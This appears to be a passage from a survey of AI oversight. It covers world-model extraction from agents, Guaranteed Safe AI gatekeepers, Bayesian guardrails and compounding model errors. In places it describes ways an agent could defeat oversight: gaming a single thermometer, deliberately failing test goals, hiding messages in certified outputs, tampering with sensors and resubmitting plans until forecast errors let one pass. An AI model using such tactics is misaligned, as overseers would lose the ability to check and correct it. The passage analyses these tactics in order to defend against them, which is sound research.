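The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky valve opens on 30% of attempts. We ask the agent to try it ten times and to use its first action to bet that the valve will open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. At $r = 2$, the first bet has a 38% chance of winning, so an ideal agent picks the second. At $r = 3$, the first bet has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. We can infer from this switch that the valve typically opens three times in ten, without asking the agent for a probability. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different $r$, which makes the estimate less precise.

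The bound is weak for rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, it determines a probability of 0.1 to within 0.045. For a probability of 0.001, the possible error is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. Reducing that error to 0.001 would require goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. A very capable agent may therefore never have learned about a rare accident that an overseer cares about. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other also excludes irreversible actions.

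Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the extracted model. Its average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

### Randomness and partial observation

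Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that act randomly, provided $\delta$ is below one half. (At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing.) For goals of depth $2n+1$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac1n, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

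The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the odds to pick the better side of each bet. Once it has chosen, it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, because the theorem sets no time limit. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

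*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. When observations are partial, simple bets no longer reveal the agent's probabilities. An agent that thinks a pipe will burst with probability 0.7 and one that thinks 0.9 both bet on the burst. Offering the agent a choice between that bet and lotteries with different known odds recovers its probability. Nayebi also shows that the agent needs memory to perform well. If two histories end in the same observation but call for confident bets on opposite outcomes, an agent that cannot tell them apart must lose on at least one.

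### One quantity or any plan

These theorems are consistent with the success of simple feedback because the two involve different tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to bring about a state at the very next step, even its optimal policy does not usefully limit what the transition probabilities could be. To open the valve, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

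Pursuing a single long-term goal does not require much information about the world either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward contains $n\log m$ bits of information about the world, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For a tank with ten temperature levels and three heater settings, this is about 16 bits, whereas a full model of the tank has 270 independent transition probabilities.

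Holding one quantity near a reference therefore takes only a very small model, often just a constant and the direction of correction, but judging arbitrary plans takes a large one. An overseer that can reliably say which of any two long plans is more likely to succeed answers the same either-or questions as the agent in Richens and colleagues' proof, so its verdicts would also encode a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

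Most oversight falls between these cases. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Similarly, an overseer concerned only with burst pipes needs to predict pressure but can ignore the heating bill. An overseer needs a global model only if it must judge every kind of harm in every state of use.

### When only the agent has a model

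Suppose the heating program has learned how the whole building works, while its overseer has one thermometer near the top of the tank. The program could find that heating only the upper layer keeps the reading at 60 °C and lowers the bill. The overseer would measure no error while the lower half of the tank went cold. The theorems prove only that an agent's choices encode the information, not that the agent plans with it, so they do not show that an agent will do this. But the better an agent is at reaching varied goals, the less an overseer can rely on harmful plans causing an early error in the one quantity it measures.

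Richens and colleagues suggest that the overseer could extract the agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. This is attractive because the extracted model gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. Unlike an activation probe, the procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it would work even if the developer kept the agent's weights private. A variant recovers the agent's own beliefs, true or false, if its choices are consistent enough with them.

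The number of test goals is a serious obstacle because it grows with the square of the number of states. A system of ten connected tanks with $10^{10}$ states has $10^{20}$ pairs of states to test. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable algorithms.

What an overseer can learn from an agent's choices also depends on the kind of goal the agent is given. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, knowing the optimal actions for every such reward still does not determine the transition probabilities. Knowing them for rewards that also depend on the next state usually does. An overseer must therefore be able to set goals in terms of the outcomes it cares about. For example, if it can only describe goals as thermometer readings, it may learn nothing about the cold water below from the agent's choices.

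The agent also has to pursue the test goals as well as it can. If it recognises the tests and deliberately chooses badly, the procedure still returns a model, with no sign that it is wrong. The overseer can compare the model's predictions with what happens in ordinary operation, but this helps little with rare events, where the guarantee is weakest.

An accurate extracted model would still only predict what is likely to happen. To approve or block a plan, the overseer would also need a precise specification of which outcomes are acceptable and a way to verify the plan against it.

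## Oversight by a world model, a specification and a verifier

*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a proposal to build overseers from a world model, a specification and a verifier. Under it, an AI system may act only after a proof or a calculated bound shows that the action is acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to undergo a change like the one in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

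### Three parts and a gate

The world model predicts every effect of the AI system's output that matters for safety. Engineers can write it by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, or have AI systems draft it as a program for experts to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A neural simulator that nobody can inspect comes just above having no model, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics comes near the top.

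The specification might forbid certain states outright or limit the probability of a harmful event. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

The *verifier* uses the world model to check whether an action, or a whole AI system, meets the specification. Ideally it produces a proof that the specification holds, or an upper limit on the probability of failure. A weaker verifier produces an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time.

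Finally, a *gatekeeper* lets through only what the verifier has certified. The AI system can supply the proof itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can trust it without understanding the AI system or even the proof.

### One dispatch order

Suppose an AI system runs the power supply of a city that uses about 800 megawatts (MW). A gas plant in the city can deliver up to 400 MW. The rest comes from distant wind farms over a line that overheats above 500 MW. Every 15 minutes the AI system sends the gas plant a *dispatch order*, which sets its output. Wind power is cheaper, so the system proposes to lower the plant's output from 380 to 330 MW.

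The world model allows any demand between 780 and 820 MW over the next 15 minutes, without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. It also assumes that the gas plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in that time. The specification limits the probability of an overloaded line to one in 350,000 per order, or about one overload in ten years.

The verifier calculates the worst case. While the plant runs, the line carries at most 820 − 330 = 490 MW. If the plant fails, the line carries the city's whole demand and overheats. The probability of an overload is therefore at most one in a million, and the gatekeeper lets the order through.

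The verifier would not pass an order for 310 MW. A demand of 815 MW would then put 505 MW on the line and overload it, and because the model does not give a probability for that demand, the verifier cannot show that the overload is rare enough.

The certificate covers only the next 15 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such short periods because they make verification easier. They also give a simple formula for how much the guarantee depends on the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

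$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand and 96 orders a day, the chance that the model gets through the day without failing is 91%. A one-in-a-million risk from the gas plant hardly matters next to the 9% chance that the model fails.

### A model can be vague and still true

The grid model contains nothing about why people switch on their ovens. Advocates think this is how world models should deal with people and other things too complex to predict. The model allows a whole set of behaviours, and the verifier has to check every one.

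Let $F(s,a)$ be the set of states that can really follow from state $s$ and action $a$, and $\hat F(s,a)$ the set that the model allows. The model is a *sound overapproximation* if

$$F(s,a) \subseteq \hat F(s,a)$$

for every state and action in its scope. If every state in $\hat F(s,a)$ is acceptable, then so is whatever really happens. The reverse does not hold, so when the gatekeeper blocks an action, the action may still have been harmless.

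Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, defends this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and this may be all that a proof needs. Such a model also doesn't require complete measurements of the starting conditions.

The price of vagueness is that the gatekeeper allows fewer actions. To keep the line at or below 500 MW, the gas plant must deliver at least the highest demand that the model allows, minus 500:

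| Demand the model allows | Gas output the gatekeeper accepts |
|---|---|
| exactly 800 MW | 300 to 400 MW |
| 780 to 820 MW | 320 to 400 MW |
| 740 to 860 MW | 360 to 400 MW |
| 700 to 900 MW | 400 MW only |
| 690 to 910 MW | nothing |

If the real demand is 800 MW, every row of the table is true. But under the model in the last row, no action is allowed, not even running the plant at full power, although the city still needs electricity. Looking further ahead has the same effect. If demand can change by 20 MW every 15 minutes, the range after an hour and a half is 680 to 920 MW, and no plan that long can pass.

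A model that allows everything is therefore sound, so a sound model is easy to find, but it is hard to find one narrow enough to permit useful actions and to know that it is still sound.

### A bound when nobody knows the right model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an overseer that has many candidate models, called theories, and doesn't know which is right. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is correct. A majority vote can go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is safe, but it gives far-fetched theories as much influence as plausible ones.

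They therefore keep only the plausible theories. Let $P(\tau \mid D)$ be the probability of theory $\tau$ after seeing the data $D$. The overseer ranks the theories by this probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the remaining set $T_\alpha$, the true theory $\tau^*$ and its probability before any data $P(\tau^*)$. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

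$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in T_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

at all times and for every action and context $x$. The data need not come from a fixed distribution, but the true theory must be among the candidates.

Suppose three theories of the city's demand have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and give a certain order a 0.1%, 2% and 30% chance of overloading the line. The average estimate, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the overseer drops the third theory and uses the highest remaining estimate, 2%. But if the theories started out equally likely, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 1/60. The overseer then keeps the third theory, and the bound is 30%.

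Bengio and colleagues saw this caution in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

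Unlike averaging, the method can block even the first attempt to tamper with the sensors. While the sensors work, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the sensors *record* harm fit the data equally well, and no amount of data will favour the first. A cautious enough overseer keeps both, so it can block the tampering if the first theory counts it as harm. An overseer that only measures error would see a normal reading.

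*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of theories with a single trained model, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor might acquire goals of its own and distort its estimates to achieve them. To guard against this, its training data distinguish "someone claimed that the line is safe" from "the line is safe", and training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

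As a guardrail, the Predictor compares the odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if it would raise the log-odds by more than a set amount. This limits the relative increase in risk, so going from 1% to 2% counts about the same as going from 0.01% to 0.02%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes harm despite its own guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that Predictors like this are very rare among all possible ones and that nothing in training favours them. The theorem does not cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power, which might worry a grid operator most. The system that would label the training data exists only as a list of requirements. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the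 Predictor with partly independent controls, for example when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch.

### The dispute over models and specifications

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) accepts that proofs about computer programs work but doubts that they can cover the physical world. One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that verifies whether a DNA sequence is too dangerous to make. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Verifying a chatbot is even harder, because nobody knows who will read its answers or what they will do with them.

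Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that much of the relevant biology is unknown. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He also argues that large AI models have far too many weights to reason about. Ammann agrees about the weights but replies that the proposal doesn't require reasoning about them, since the verifier checks outputs against the world model.

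Ammann proposes a sound overapproximation for viruses. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that lets the virus in. This would take much less work than simulating a body. However, the check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it covers only viruses entering cells. Dickson also mentions harmful DNA that someone inserts into cells with gene-editing tools.

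Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a more modest approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. This avoids modelling the human body, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

Ammann largely concedes the point about open domains. She considers the approach unsuited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It fits non-chaotic domains that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains.

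A commenter on the reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates describe a narrow method when asked whether it is feasible, but cite an urgent need for guarantees on advanced AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do. That is a good reason to pursue the work, though it leaves much of what people use AI for unverified.

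Human psychology is a problem even in a narrow domain, because a very capable AI system might hide a message to its operators in its certified outputs. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the *only* acceptable one. The AI system can then convey at most one bit, by giving the solution or declining to.

In the grid example, the gatekeeper accepts 81 outputs in whole megawatts, from 320 to 400. Each order can therefore carry over six bits, and a day's orders can carry about 600 bits, enough for a message of 75 letters. If the specification also requires the cheapest safe order, only 320 MW passes, but few tasks have a single correct answer. One commenter proposes assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits, and admits that nobody knows what the number should be.

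Specifications raise a similar difficulty. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, so it is unclear how to define misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute can stop tracking harm once an AI system optimises for the substitute.

Ammann replies that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can list the states that a particular system must not enter, or require only that a backup controller could still rescue the system. Other safety methods also depend on some idea of acceptable behaviour, and a written specification at least lets outsiders find its gaps. This reply is convincing for an overloaded power line, because engineers already agree on the limit, but it helps little with misinformation, because people disagree about how to define it.

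### Does a guarantee need a monitor?

The same critical comment calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. In the original proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trusted backup if any appear.

The verifier proves that an action is safe *if* the model is sound, so the monitor looks for evidence that it isn't. Suppose demand rises to 825 MW while the gas plant runs at 330 MW. The model allowed for at most 820 MW, so it was wrong and the certificate no longer guarantees safety. But the line is carrying 495 MW, and the operator can still raise the plant's output before demand reaches 830 MW.

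The objection is stronger against the word "guaranteed", because nobody can prove that a model of a city's demand is sound. Confidence in the model has to come from past readings, expert review and the monitor itself, which is the kind of evidence the proposal was supposed to improve on. Ammann accepts that the approach does not promise complete safety but argues that it at least makes its assumptions explicit.

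A monitor also needs time to work, which the proof does not guarantee. With the cheapest certified order, 320 MW, the line reaches its limit at a demand of exactly 820 MW, so the first reading that shows the model is wrong is also an overload. Setting the limit in the specification at 490 MW instead of 500 can restore some margin, but it burns more gas. No such margin exists in cases where the first wrong prediction is itself the disaster.

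### What ARIA dropped and what it kept

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

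In November 2025, the agency changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. He had also concluded that he probably would not have chosen any of the applicants.

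Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. ARIA redirected £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann says the programme also changed because a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

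The programme still includes world models, specifications, proofs and runtime monitoring. One kind of specification it plans to support limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, much as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail does. For monitoring, researchers are to build tools that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and flag anomalies that may affect safety. Some planned applications combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a certificate for how the three behave together.

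The stated reasons do not include the method failing a technical test. But ARIA dropped the part of the plan that would have made gatekeepers a general condition for deploying powerful AI, and its first applications are now in software, where the critics had the fewest doubts. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

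The change is also relevant to another of Dickson's arguments. He expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help with models and specifications before becoming dangerous. Ammann expects AI to help with all three, but she also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully.

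### Where verified models already work

Formal verification has succeeded most clearly in software, where the model describes something people wrote. Engineers have verified seL4, the small core of an operating system. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention medical-device software, aircraft controllers and probabilistic guarantees that robots will avoid collisions.

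The guarantee is weaker when software interacts with the physical world. Self-driving cars use proofs about simplified models of the road, but as Dickson notes, no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Engineers also verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

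Power grids lie between these cases, because the physics is well understood but customer behavior is not. Ammann considers grids a good fit, and her thesis lists dispatch among the possible applications, though it describes no grid that already works this way.

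## How errors in a world model grow

The formula from Dalrymple and colleagues treats a world model as either right or wrong at each step, but most learned models are slightly wrong almost everywhere. These small errors can make an overseer's verdict badly wrong if the forecast covers many steps, the system has many variables, or an agent searches for plans that pass a check against the model.

### Adding up over the horizon

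Suppose an overseer wants to know the probability that a plan causes a violation within $H$ steps. At every step, the model gives a probability distribution over the next state. Its one-step error is the *total variation distance*,

$$e = \max_{s,a}\; \tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \big|\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big|,$$

which is the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event one step ahead. If a valve sticks on 0.3% of attempts and the model puts this at 0.2%, the error is 0.001.

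Now run the model and the real system side by side, from the same state and with the same plan. Their distributions overlap except for a fraction $e$, so we can pair the random outcomes in such a way that both reach the same next state with a probability of at least $1-e$. They then stay together for all $H$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-e)^H$. A violation can happen in one and not the other only if they have separated, so

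$$\big|\hat P(\text{violation}) - P(\text{violation})\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; H e.$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 1000$, the simple bound $He$ equals 1, so a forecast of zero risk is compatible with any real risk. The sharper bound still allows a real risk of 63%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that errors can add up this fast. In their example, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad state. A model makes this mistake if it omits an equipment failure that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening at each step.

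To keep the error below 1% over 1,000 steps, $e$ must be no more than about 0.00001. Ruling out an omitted failure with that probability at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 observations of the same state and action with no failures.

The usual *simulation lemma* concerns total reward rather than a single violation. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that its bound grows with the square of the horizon, because an early mistake affects every later step. If an overseer forecasts how many hours a tank will be cold, with one-hour steps and $e = 0.001$, the forecast can be wrong by about 5 hours over 100 hours and by about 19 hours over 200.

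Total variation is a poor measure for small numerical errors. A model that predicts 60.00 °C when the water will be at 60.01 °C has $e = 1$, because the two predictions do not overlap at all. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure how far the predicted state is from the real one. Suppose each step stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $K$, and the model adds a new error of at most $e$, which is now a distance. The gap $d_n$ after $n$ steps then satisfies

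$$d_{n+1} \le K d_n + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_n \le e\,\frac{K^n - 1}{K - 1}.$$

With $e = 0.01$, $K = 1.1$ and $n = 50$, the bound is about 11.6, more than 1,100 times the error of a single step. It depends strongly on $K$:

| Stretch per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K = 0.9$ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $K = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| $K = 1.1$ | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

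Linear systems without randomness can reach the bound. $K$ is the smaller of the model's stretch factor and the real system's, so a very smooth model can keep $K$ small. But if the real system stretches distances and the model doesn't, the model's one-step error has to be large somewhere.

When $K$ is below 1, the error levels off. Ordinary feedback, which corrects measured errors, can keep $K$ below 1 and so also make a system easier to predict. For example, the tank controller with $k = 2$ per hour shrinks any temperature difference to 61% in 15 minutes. As long as the heater stays within its limits and the model includes the controller, the forecast error never exceeds about 2.5 times the error of one step.

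### Measured accuracy over long forecasts

These bounds describe the worst case, and learned simulators often do better. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four of them on simple physical tasks. One had fairly low error at first, but it grew exponentially with the horizon. The other three deteriorated less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

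In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. On a standard scale of visual difference, where 0 means identical, its error was 0.047 for 128-frame forecasts and 0.091 for 512-frame forecasts, so the error roughly doubled as the length quadrupled. The error of a rival model, Cosmos-Predict2, rose from 0.164 to 0.315 over the same lengths. These scores are a weak measure of whether the robot's task succeeds, because an image of a gripper just missing a banana differs by very few pixels from an image of it grasping the banana.

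*PAN* (2025) also found that every video model it compared became less consistent over longer forecasts, at widely varying rates, and that predicting single steps well did not guarantee stability later. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one type of model began to deviate substantially around step 50 of 100 in several robot tasks.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to serve as world models for text environments, predicting how each environment responds to an agent's actions. They let agents solve tasks inside the model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. For one of their models, the replayed actions succeeded 96%, 91% and 92% as often as agents working directly in three structured environments. In a simulated online shop, they succeeded only 67% as often.

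Some individual results are much worse than these averages. In one text game, the agent GPT-4o-mini solved every task inside the world model, but only 69% of its solutions worked when replayed in the real game. It solved 97% of the tasks when it played the real game from the start.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of a simulated company's cash, customers and open issues. GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored 92.7 out of 100 one step ahead and 69.5 ten steps ahead. Repeating the last known figures scored 90.1 and 59.2 respectively, so one-step accuracy is a very weak test here.

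The paper's own model lists the changes at all ten steps in one pass, instead of feeding each predicted state back into the model. It scored 81.7 at ten steps. Inserting a false fact, a weekly loss of $5,000, into the starting state lowered its score by 1.7 points on average, compared with 11.1 points for a similar model that predicts one step at a time.

Another of their tests matters more for oversight. They continued the same company history under three strategies, such as cutting costs or growing aggressively, and had each model forecast the result of one of them. Two models that worked from the raw history were worse at matching forecasts to strategies than a forecaster that ignored the strategy. An overseer cannot use such a model to compare actions, even if its average accuracy is respectable. The new model beat the strategy-blind forecaster by a small but significant margin.

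An overseer will often lack such measurements for its own model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) finds that most benchmarks report success at only one horizon and don't show how performance changes as the horizon grows.

### The price of covering every state

Ten thousand simulated runs estimate a single plan's risk under the model to within about one percentage point, whether the system has two variables or two hundred. The computation becomes prohibitive when the overseer wants a guarantee for every state and every possible disturbance.

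*Reachability analysis* provides such a guarantee. It divides the range of each variable into cells and marks every cell that contains an unacceptable state. It then marks every cell from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance could push the system into a marked cell. It repeats this step until no new cells are marked. If the system starts in an unmarked cell, the controller can keep it safe forever, provided the model is a sound overapproximation.

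With 100 cells per variable, four bytes per cell and a computer that processes a billion cells per second, the costs are:

| Variables | Cells | Storage | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | 4 megabytes | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 8 | $10^{16}$ | 40,000 terabytes | 116 days |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

Even a simple model of a drone has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Using ten cells per variable would reduce the six-variable table to a million cells. But the calculation has to account for every state within a cell, so with large cells it may mark almost everything, much as the vaguest model of the city's electricity demand allowed no action.

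*Decomposition* splits the system into parts and analyses each separately. Two groups of three variables need two million cells instead of $10^{12}$. This loses nothing if the groups are independent. If they influence each other, each analysis has to use the worst case for the other group, and will reject some safe states.

A shared limit causes similar waste. If two districts share a 500-megawatt line, separate analyses might cap each at 250. One district then could not use 300 while the other used 150, although the line could carry both.

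A shared control is more dangerous. Suppose one 6-kilowatt heater serves two tanks that each lose 5 kilowatts. Analyzing each tank separately would show that the heater can keep it warm, but the heater cannot keep both warm at once. A sound analysis has to divide the heater's capacity between the tanks in advance, which again rules out some safe states.

A *certificate function* $B(s)$ avoids the table. It must be zero or below at every starting state and above zero at every unacceptable state. From any state where $B$ is zero or below, the controller's action must also lead to another such state, whatever the disturbance. If all three conditions hold, the system can never reach an unacceptable state. A neural network can represent $B$ for a drone in less than a megabyte.

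Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so it is difficult to prove that they hold everywhere. If they hold at a million random states, we can be 95% confident that they fail in less than three millionths of the state space. On the six-variable grid, that could still be three million cells. Ruling out these failures requires a search over all states, which becomes hard again as the network and the number of variables grow. If training finds no certificate, the overseer also doesn't know whether the system is unsafe or the training failed.

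### Searching for the model's mistakes

An agent that searches for good plans may be drawn to those few bad cells, which a system moving at random would rarely enter.

Suppose the tank's heating program has 1,000 cheap plans, all of which would let the water fall to 48 °C. The overseer blocks any plan with a forecast minimum below 50 °C, and its forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 °C. It blocks 97.7% of these plans, but about 23 pass. If the program submits a new plan after each refusal, it has about a 50% chance of getting one approved within 30 tries.

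The program can exploit forecast errors without being designed to deceive anyone. Cheap plans tend to heat too little, so a very cheap plan that passes has probably passed by mistake. A longer search also finds bigger mistakes, since the largest overestimate averages 3.2 degrees among 1,000 forecasts and 4.9 degrees among a million. Real forecast errors are similar for similar plans, which slows a blind search, but an agent that learns from each refusal could find the errors much faster.

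*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if an agent can adjust its policy continuously, every model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good. This is because some small change to the policy must improve the predicted result and worsen the real one. The result holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not always rule out exploitability either.

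The theorem says nothing about how large the reversals are, and many will be too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks when a model can confidently prefer the worse policy, by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$ under both the model and reality. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a one-step error of $e$, this cannot happen while the effective horizon is below roughly

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon / e}.$$

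For $e = 0.001$ and a margin of one step's full reward, the limit is about 32 steps. Planning ten times further ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

Jiang and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation when they trained robot policies entirely inside their video model. The success rate in the model could keep rising while the success rate in the real test environment lagged behind. Sometimes the video showed a successful grasp when the same actions failed in the real environment.

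Accuracy on a test set may not reveal the problem. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a small world model whose one-step errors differed sevenfold. On the longer navigation task, the two most accurate versions planned worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not explain the poor planning. Still, the result resembles the house-heating experiment by Raisch and colleagues, in which the best predictor was by far the worst controller.

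The 2022 survey describes a version of the simulation lemma that helps explain such cases. It uses the model's average error on its training data instead of its worst error, but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data, and optimisation increases that term.

### Partial remedies

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several ways to limit compounding errors and concludes that none eliminates them. The simplest way is to forecast only a few steps, then start again from a real observation. Jiang and colleagues started some forecasts just before the point where the robot usually failed, instead of at the beginning of the task. This raised average success on two groups of tasks from 79.7% to 82.5%.

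An overseer with a short horizon misses later harm, as in the tank simulation, where a horizon of four was too short to include the morning showers. Longer forecasts can also be better for training. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, they produced better policies within the range tested.

A model can also take larger steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared a robot model that needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead with one that makes the same prediction in a single step. The multi-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the single-step model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. An overseer could use both, although the single-step model may miss a brief violation within its step.

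An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models. Suppose the heating program's overseer requires five models to agree that the water will stay above 50 °C. If their errors are independent, the chance that a 48-degree plan passes falls from 1 in 44 to 1 in 160 million. If half the variance of each error is common to all five models, the chance falls only to about 1 in 2,900. The smaller improvement is more realistic, because models trained on the same data are likely to share some errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the usual five models as inadequate for long forecasts and uses 100.

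Overseers can also use a model's estimated reliability directly. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to score how unreliable each piece of predicted video is, and reduced the reward for success in unreliable pieces. Average success in simulation rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, while a simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' method reached 60.9%. This small lead is weak evidence that their method is better, because Chen and colleagues tuned the size of the reduction separately for each group of tasks. On a real robot, their policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, and the simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' method succeeded in 29.

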